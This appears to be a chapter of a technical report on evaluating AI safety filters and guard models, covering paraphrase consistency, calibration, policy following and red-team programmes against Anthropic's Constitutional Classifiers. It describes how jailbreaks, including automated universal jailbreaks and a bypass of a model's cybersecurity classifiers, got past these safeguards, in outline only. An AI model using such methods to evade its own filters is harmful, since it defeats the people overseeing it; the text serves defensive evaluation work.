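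Scores are lower on harder material. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested detection systems on text from 13 combinations of language and country. Their combined system used patterns for items with a regular format and GPT-4o for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. It found 60.5% of the items, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for conventional name-finding models. An item counted only if the system marked exactly the right characters, and the conventional models could recognise far fewer types of data, so the comparison overstates the combined system's advantage.

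Patterns caused false positives there too. The "24" in "24 Lincoln Avenue" fits a pattern for ages, and a single number can fit the patterns for several types of data. Rajgarhia and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose between labels and to reject short numbers that made no sense in context. This step and a rule for overlapping items together raised the system's overall score from 0.51 to 0.66 out of 1.

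Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, similarly divide the work between a learned detector and ordinary code. The detector can often recognise an email address from its format alone but needs supporting context before it labels a string of digits as a bank account. It also flags a supposed card number even if it fails its checksum, a calculation that catches mistyped digits. They leave that test to ordinary code, which can apply it more reliably.

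Hsu and Berlin also found doubtful labels in the test data. One widely used dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They wrote a detailed definition for each type of data and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the examples. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, 59% to 86% of the positive examples lost their label. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed cases and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time. Hsu and Berlin's detector found the largest share of items in 11 of 14 comparisons under their own labels, and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

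## Benchmarks of learned classifiers on paraphrase and new data

A learned classifier should recognise a harmful reply even when its wording is new. Several recent benchmarks measure how often guard models do so, and how well they perform on unfamiliar languages, harms and policies.

### Three kinds of guard model

Many guard models are language models that a developer has trained further on labelled examples, using a fixed list of categories such as violence, self-harm and privacy. Some output their classification as text, while others end in a small layer that outputs scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a guard model that outputs scores. It takes a prompt and a reply together and predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant complied, and whether the reply is harmful.

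The refund shop's rule about unsupported promises isn't in any standard list of categories. The shop could instead give a general model a written policy, such as "Block any reply that promises a refund the order record does not support", and change the rule later by editing the sentence. Developers also train guard models to follow written policies. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one that can apply its default policy, a narrower or wider version, or new rules.

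A probe is much smaller. As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a vector, and a probe is a simple classifier that reads those vectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. If hₜ is the vector at token t, the token's score is

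sₜ = σ(w · hₜ),

where w is a list of learned weights and σ, as before, keeps the result between 0 and 1. An average over a long text can hide a short harmful passage, so one version keeps a running average,

eₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × eₜ₋₁,

and uses its highest value. Suppose four consecutive tokens in a 100-token text score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The plain average is only 0.13, but the running average reaches 0.85.

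The researchers estimate, for illustration, that this probe adds about 0.1% to the main model's computation. It performed better than a separate classifier that adds 2% and worse than one that adds 9%. They tested it only on prompts, and nobody had attacked it directly. A probe could also score replies while the main model writes them, but a company that rents a closed model usually can't access the vectors the probe would need.

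The three designs give an auditor different things to inspect:

| Guard model | What an auditor can read | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | the categories and the score for each reply | where the model draws the line within a category |
| Written policy | the rule, in ordinary language | whether the model applies the rule as written |
| Probe | a score for every token | what feature of the text the weights respond to |

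### Detection rates on model replies

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, tested 23 systems on model outputs. An uncensored language model wrote replies to 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of ten categories, and to 300 benign ones. A second uncensored model then rewrote every reply sentence by sentence.

The researchers added the paraphrasing step after a suspicious result on prompts. A small Mistral model had detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. When a different model paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. The small model's detections had apparently relied partly on the other Mistral model's style, so the paraphrasing is there to disguise where a text came from. The main results don't show whether a system gives the original and the paraphrase the same verdict.

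These are some of the results for outputs, with each system judging one reply at a time:

| System | Type | Harmful replies detected | Benign replies blocked | Seconds per reply | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | general | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
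| gpt-oss-120b | general | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
| Lakera Guard | specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | free tier |
| Llama Guard 4 | specialised | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | $0.10 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | specialised | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | $0.03 |

The differences in detection among the first five could be due to chance. Their false positive rates matter more to a shop that sends ten thousand replies a day, nearly all of them harmless. At Ministral's rate, the shop would block about 690 harmless replies a day. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 benign replies, but with a sample that small, its true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

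The 23 systems caught an average of 95% of replies about physical harm but 78% of those about manipulation, which includes scams and misinformation. Their lowest average, 72%, was for replies about cheating, plagiarism, false credentials and spam. Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of these.

Results for prompts are a poor guide to results for replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 92.1% of the harmful replies but only 64.6% of the harmful prompts. A general model's score also depends on its instructions. In a separate test on prompts, GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with a three-sentence instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not, and 86.1% with a longer, policy-style instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer version. Waibl and colleagues used the three-sentence instruction for every general model, so some could do better than the benchmark suggests.

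The test was easier than real traffic because it included no borderline cases and because the rewriting model tended to remove hedges, which made harmful replies more blatant. One researcher checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. Borderline cases could matter a great deal for Qwen3Guard, which has a middle label, "controversial", that the score above counts as harmful. If an operator lets controversial replies through, detection falls to 88.8%, even on these clear-cut cases.

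Waibl and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct, because they were testing recognition of harmful intent and content. A high score therefore gives the shop little reason to expect a guard model to catch "Every penny you paid is on its way home" when no refund exists.

### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

Pinneri and Louizos directly measured how consistently guard models score paraphrases of the same reply, starting from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language. A small language model reworded each reply and discarded versions that it judged to have a different meaning. The guard models scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A reply counted as a flip if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of the 0.5 cut-off.

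The first three columns of figures show the percentage of replies that flipped, grouped by the score of the original. The last two give the average of the three groups, before and after the training described below:

| Guard model | Unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous | Safe (0.75–1) | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 44.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 50.9 | 18.2 |
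| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 27.9 | 9.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 29.8 | 15.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 35.0 | 6.5 |

Worryingly, at least a third of the replies that each model confidently blocked had a paraphrase that the same model would pass. Paraphrasing hardly ever led a model to block a reply it had confidently passed.

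A reply counts as a flip if any of its paraphrases flips, so these figures aren't error rates for single replies. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 40% of replies would count as flips. Round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that some groups contained only a few replies. The averages weight all three groups equally, however many replies each contained.

Style alone can change a classifier's score. The researchers wrote 15 to 18 versions each of a refusal and an expression of agreement, and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. Llama Guard 3 scored "That's a great point." at 0.98 but "Boom! That's the truth." at only 0.61. It scored "I cannot assist with that." at 0.96 and "Let's move on to another topic." at 0.72. All four pass at the shop's current cut-off, but a stricter one of 0.8 would block the livelier agreement and the more tactful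 refusal.

### What a flip proves

When a rule depends only on meaning and two replies with the same meaning get different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose the classifier blocks "We will refund your order in full" and passes "You will get all your money back". The block is wrong if the customer has a valid claim, and the pass is wrong if the claim has expired, so someone has to check the order.

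Flips therefore give only a minimum number of errors. If a classifier passes seven of ten versions of a reply and blocks three, it has made at least three errors and possibly seven. If it passes all ten, as a filter that passes everything would, it has no flips but may have made either no errors or ten.

The argument also fails if the paraphrase changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their automatic judge against 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, 64% met the researchers' standard. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised that share to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the true equivalents. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access." Llama Guard scored the first 0.21 and the second 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so the meanings aren't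 quite the same. In another pair, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. The demand is similar, but the second is a familiar taunt, and a reasonable policy might treat it more severely.

### Training for consistency

The researchers' remedy uses the paraphrases themselves and needs no human labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores pᵢ, they choose a target score t and train the model to reduce

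(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − t|.

The choice of target mattered. Suppose five versions of an abusive remark score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.55, so training towards it would teach the model to pass all five. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to how the scores are skewed. Here a few scores are much higher than the rest, so their method sets the target at the 25th percentile, 0.3, and the model learns to block all five. If a few scores are much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

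Training towards the mean often gave the fewest flips, but did so by pushing scores upwards. Some models no longer confidently blocked anything in the test, and accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labelled replies. The researchers' method reduced flips in all six models and improved BeaverTails accuracy in five. The larger Llama Guard's accuracy, for example, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

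This suggests that consistency training usually moved verdicts in the right direction, but it can't guarantee that for any particular set. After training, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" 0.12 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.44. It now blocks both sentences, though both look harmless out of context.

The gains also shrank when the researchers reworded replies in styles they had not used in training: Shakespearean speech, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell for all six models, but flips among confidently safe replies rose for three of them, including the larger Granite Guardian, where they went from 18.9% to 26.9%.

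### New languages and unfamiliar harms

Changing the language of a text alters its wording more than paraphrasing does. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages, gives guard models a written policy and dialogues to judge. Every family of models did best in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 out of 100. The researchers call such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with little training data.

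Developers can't easily collect labelled examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains on machine translations into only 13 of them, in the hope that the training carries over to the other languages in each group. A blocklist entry such as "will refund" matches nothing in French, so someone has to add French phrases. A French-speaking employee could confirm that those phrases work as written, but the shop would need a labelled French test set to measure how well the classifier works in French.

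Guard models can also recognise some kinds of harm that were left out of their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four risk topics from the training data and then tested the model on harmful prompts about them. The model did about as well as before on three topics, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. One possible reason is that copyright violations don't resemble other harmful requests. A request for a song's lyrics contains no hostile or dangerous language, and it is impermissible because of who owns the song.

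Specialised subjects cause similar problems for guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) covers areas such as programming and cybersecurity, where five models had F1 scores below 0.1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful material caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Most of the other models did better on conversations than on isolated statements or instructions, probably because a conversation gives more context. This result favours filters that read the prompt along with the reply.

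Public benchmarks may also overstate how well the models perform. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that benchmark material had leaked into the training data.

### Following a policy that changes

An operator who can edit the policy still needs the model to follow the edited version. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The model had to list every rule that the conversation broke.

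The first policy has about 16 separate rules. In the shop, one might be "Do not promise a refund after 30 days". The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as "unless the item arrived damaged" and "if the customer paid by gift card, mention store credit". The third expresses the same kind of structure in an invented vocabulary that the policy itself defines, so the model can't fall back on familiar ideas about safety. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the model's list was exactly right:

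| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| The same model, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The scoring is strict because a model must judge every rule in a policy correctly. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 52% of the time. Errors in the labels also limit the score. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the right answers, and experts agreed with the models over 90% of the time on a sample. If 98% of the labels were right, a perfect guard model would match all 33 labels in a typical third-level policy only about half the time.

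The drop from the first column to the second is still informative, especially for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI designed to follow written policies. It did far better when the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the exceptions relevant to that rule. A shop could do the same by sending each rule to the guard model separately, but this would require many more calls.

Some of the mistakes resemble those of a word list. Zhang and colleagues found that models matched words in the conversation regardless of who had said them or whether the sentence negated them. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had rejected it or attributed it to someone else. In the shop, "I can't promise that you will get all your money back" might count as a promise.

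Training on more policies helped mainly with policies of the same kind. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policy text to a small guard model's training raised its score on a matching benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed its results on two others.

### Scores that mean what they say

A classifier's score would be more useful if it were a reliable probability. The shop could let the filter decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. A model is calibrated if its verdicts are right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and so on. Researchers usually sort verdicts into bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

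ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N verdicts fall in band b. If the model is 95% confident in all its verdicts and 75% of them are right, the error is 0.20. A shop that reviewed only verdicts below 90% confidence would then review none of them and get a quarter wrong.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured how accurate general models' confidence was when they acted as moderators, and found average errors from 0.127 to 0.368. These averages can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much, so its error was only 0.03 on harmful texts but 0.73 on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall error but missed more harmful texts than any other model.

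Accurate classifiers can also have unreliable confidence estimates. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the leading guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate tested, but their confidence estimates were less trustworthy than those of the paper's own model, which had an average error of 0.0875. Adding a second model to predict when the first is wrong doesn't solve the problem. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best such pairing still had an error of 0.206 on datasets it hadn't trained on.

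Poor confidence scores are most harmful when an operator can tolerate very few false positives. At a threshold that blocked 1% of benign texts, Na found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and a guard model that reasons in writing caught 10.1%. The second model gave nearly all its verdicts extreme scores, which left little room to adjust the threshold. With the same 1% limit, *ExpGuard* (2026) reported that Llama Guard 3 caught 48.1% of harmful replies about finance, medicine and law, and its predecessor caught 14.0%. Both Llama Guard models are older, but the results show how far detection can fall below a headline benchmark score when the limit on false positives is strict.

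Consistency and calibration seem to be related. Pinneri and Louizos's training cut calibration error by up to 40%, although they hadn't aimed for that. Rescaling the scores, a standard remedy that needs some labelled examples, also reduced the rate of flips among ambiguous replies, from about 50% to 3% for ShieldGemma. But rescaling leaves every score on the same side of the cut-off, so it changes no verdicts and can reduce this rate only by changing which replies count as ambiguous.

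### Can an explanation make a verdict auditable?

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Auditors can use this reasoning as the readable rule that a classifier otherwise lacks, but only if the verdict is actually based on it. *ConsisGuard* (2026) requires both that the reasoning apply the policy correctly and that the verdict follow from the reasoning. Most evaluations check only whether the verdict is right. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) adds that developers of reasoning guard models generally don't publish tests of whether the explanations are faithful.

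Na's experiments give reason to doubt that written reasoning helps a classifier reach its verdict. Na trained two versions of a small Llama model on the same examples, one with written reasoning and one without. The version with reasoning scored 81.35 and the version without scored 81.42, so the reasoning did not improve accuracy. When Na had a reasoning model regenerate its explanation several times, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of texts. Na also trained a probe to read the verdict from the model's internal activity. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful averaged about 0.67 both near the start of the explanation and at the end, which suggests that the model had settled on its answer before explaining it.

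The stable verdicts are weak evidence on their own, because sound reasoning would reach the same conclusion each time. The probe result is stronger evidence. A more direct test would be to alter a step in the explanation and check whether the verdict changes. The models were also small and the labelling tasks short, and Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several interacting rules. The SafePyramid results fit this expectation. More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-5.5 with separate rules, but it raised a more lenient score by 14.5 points on the policies with invented vocabulary.

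In *RealGuard* (2026), the guard model reaches its verdict without writing anything, and a second component writes an explanation if someone asks for one. This saves time, but the paper acknowledges that a useful explanation may not reflect what caused the decision, and that a fluent one can support a wrong verdict.

An explanation can still help a person check a single decision. Suppose the classifier blocks a reply and gives the explanation "This promises a full refund, but the return period ended on 3 May." The manager can look up the date to see whether the block was justified or a mistake, whatever really produced the verdict. But the manager can't tell from this check what the filter will do with the next reply. When a filter blocks a banned phrase, the match is the complete reason for the block, so the same phrase will always be blocked again.

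### How much further than a word list?

Learned classifiers cover more wordings than lists do. The best systems in BELLS-O caught about 95% of harmful replies without a list of the sentences in them, and paraphrasing part of the prompt set changed most scores very little. By contrast, a regular-expression filter in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) lost 15 and 25 percentage points of coverage on two kinds of attack when researchers paraphrased them.

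Those numbers can't be subtracted from each other because they come from different texts and use different definitions of success. BELLS-O didn't include a word list, and Pinneri and Louizos didn't run one on their paraphrases. The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues ran word lists and guard models on the same web sentences, but most of those sentences had no reliable labels. Average detection and consistency also measure different things, since a classifier can catch 95% of harmful replies and still pass one of ten rewordings of a reply it blocks.

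The shop could make the comparison itself. It would need a few hundred real replies, several rewordings of each that a person had checked, and a label for each based on the order record. It could then set the classifier to block the same share of good replies as the list does, and count how many false promises each filter let through and how often each gave different results for rewordings of the same reply.

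## Red-team tests and production records

Benchmarks use texts chosen in advance, but a person who wants a forbidden reply can keep changing the request until something works. Companies therefore pay red teams to attack a system and find its weaknesses before others do. One of the most detailed public records of such attacks concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

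### A written policy that generates training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The list becomes a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the whole list, then writes replies to them.
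2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known styles of attack.
3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers train one classifier on prompts and another on replies, adding a pool of harmless text to reduce false positives.

An auditor can read the constitution, but the trained classifier makes the decisions. To change a rule, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

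The reply classifier works while the model writes. At each token it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. If sₜ is the raw score at token t, training uses

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches live use, where one high score ends the reply for good. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

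### The first red team

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the low end of that range.

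None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. None contained more than five answers at a similar level of detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

One report initially seemed to succeed on every question because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Like many faults in grammar engines, the error was in the code around the rule, so testing the classifier alone would have missed it.

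Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute, gave it a policy on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. It stopped over 95% of them, while the model's own training stopped 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people attacked for thousands of hours.

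### Reading the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that some attacks had got past the first design with replies that looked harmless unless the reader also had the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in theory. Anthropic's new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt as well as the reply. Suppose a customer tells the refund shop's assistant, "If you owe me money, say that my parcel arrived on Tuesday." The reply "Your parcel arrived on Tuesday" is then a promise, which a filter can detect only by reading both messages.

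The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, because a larger model processed every reply. To reduce this, the researchers put a classifier that needs little computation in front of it, which screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user.

In the final system, the low-compute screen is a probe on Claude's internal activity. It uses all the model's layers, and its training averages the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. The training also gives each token t a weight proportional to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the averaged score. Two replies can begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one turns harmful later, and equal weights would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. With the exponential weights,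 low-scoring tokens hardly count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and give high scores only once harmful text appears.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with an open model of 27 billion parameters. A probe on it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. In the final system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. A second classifier then read those exchanges, and the system combined the two scores:

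final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

A similar combination of a probe and a classifier did better than either alone in tests on stored attacks, apparently because their mistakes overlap less than those of two classifiers.

Red teams attacked four systems with eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk" success if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

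| System | Attempts | High-risk successes | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one success took 30 hours to find.

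The drop in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, and each attempt were independent, the last would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through the programme, so the success rates aren't strictly comparable.

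### Reconciling the published figures

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports 87% fewer refusals and about 1% of added compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving. Each figure has a different baseline:

| Published claim | Baseline | Compared with the rebuilt first design |
|---|---|---|
| 87% fewer refusals | the 0.38% from the 2025 test | about a third fewer |
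| 40 times less compute | the exchange classifier alone | 29 times less |
| about 1% added compute | the cost of running Claude Opus 4 | 3.5% of the old filter's cost |

The last row is consistent with the earlier figures, since if the first filter added 23.7% to the model's compute, 3.5% of that is 0.8%. The refusal claim presents the final system more favorably than the other claims do, because that system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

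Sources also differ on how many universal jailbreaks succeeded against the first design. Sharma and colleagues found none against the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic's summary mentions one, probably from a public challenge that the company held in February 2025, after the first paper. Cunningham and colleagues count four against the rebuilt version, which had a far lower refusal rate. To count, these four needed to produce only half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

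Success rates for individual attacks depend on which attacks the researchers chose. Anthropic reports in its summary that the classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4% on automated attacks, which the researchers had filtered to those that worked on an unprotected model. On a sample of the red team's own prompts, the rate fell from about 14% to 0.5%. The initial rate was low because the attackers had often altered the questions so much that even a model with no safety training gave few useful answers.

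### Later attacks

Anthropic also reported in its summary that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues presented what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested that attack in May on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology prompts and the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the classifier.

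The attack also reduced the models' capability by less than 5%. Attacks often do more damage, because the unusual prompts that get past a filter tend to confuse the model too. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one earlier attack had cut a model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another had cut it to 32%. The researchers had warned that someone could probably find attacks that did less damage.

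Automation also makes hours of human effort a poorer measure of a filter's strength. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it met its goal of building a method that finds at least as much as all its bounty participants combined. It had compared its automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September.

### What zero failures can prove

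If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a success, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This rule gave the 1% bound for the shop's sample of 300 replies.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

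| Trials without a universal jailbreak | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the final system | 198,000 | 0.0015% |
| Active participants in the first programme | 183 | 1.6% |
| Reports in the first programme | 113 | 2.7% |

The first row is much too optimistic because one person may send a thousand variations of a single idea, and if the idea is bad, they all fail for the same reason. Counting people is more reasonable, but they may share techniques, and the next attacker may not resemble them. The sample also doesn't include automated attacks invented after 2025.

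A successful attack proves that a filter has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that a particular person didn't find one with the tools and time they had. That is still useful. If only a few specialists can break a filter, and each attack takes weeks, the filter keeps out nearly everyone else, at least until someone publishes or automates the method.

### A threshold with a bound on expected error

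Operators can make firmer claims about ordinary traffic with conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method sets a classifier's threshold so that its expected error stays below a chosen limit.

Suppose the shop collects n false promises that its assistant has written, and its classifier gives each one a score. The filter will block any reply with a score of at least λ. Let m(λ) be the number of the collected promises that score below λ, and would therefore get through. The shop picks the largest λ for which

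(m(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The next false promise then gets through with probability at most α. With 199 examples and α = 0.05, the filter may miss up to nine, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The added 1 is for the next promise, which is counted as a miss because its outcome is unknown.

The proof assumes only that the next promise is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, and it gets through in only ten of them. This holds however the classifier works and however good it is, but a poor classifier gets a low threshold and blocks many honest replies.

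The method also handles losses of different sizes. If the shop wants to wrongly promise no more than $1 per reply on average, and no single loss can exceed $200, it needs

(total loss on the sample + 200) / (n + 1) ≤ 1.

With 999 sample replies, the total may be up to $800.

This bounds the expected error, averaged over the samples the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that lets through more than 5%. A strict limit also requires many examples. For α = 0.1%, the shop needs at least 999 false promises, and the filter must catch every one.

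The bound holds only while new false promises resemble the old ones. If the probability of any event changes by at most δ between the old promises and the new ones, the bound weakens from α to α + δ. A new model or a holiday sale could cause such a shift, and the shop can detect it by labelling fresh samples. An attacker who searches for low-scoring wordings can push δ close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

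### A hundred harmful outputs in a million

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful outputs are rare. If a share π of outputs is harmful, and the filter catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Take a million outputs, 100 of them harmful. A filter that detects 95% raises 95 true alarms and misses five. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also raises about 500 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are correct:

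| Harmful outputs per million | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |

These rates resemble Anthropic's but don't describe its real traffic. The 95% comes from automated attacks in 2025. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final system scored conversations without blocking any. It is the share of all traffic the system would have refused, so it includes any correct refusals.

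Operators can count alarms exactly and have people check them, but they have no record of which outputs the filter missed. In the example, the five missed outputs are among 999,405 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 on average to find one.

Comparing one classifier with another gives an estimate that takes less work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that asks Claude to assess the safety of each conversation just after it replies. The monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. This comparison won't reveal cases that both classifiers miss. The 1% false positive rate would make the monitor poorly suited to automatic blocking, but it gives each conversation a priority score so that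 reviewers can begin with the most serious. Anthropic reports that since June the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### Classifiers in public use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers on cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws that the researchers had reported Fable 5 finding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

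In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is little guide to how the classifier will handle the next one. Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

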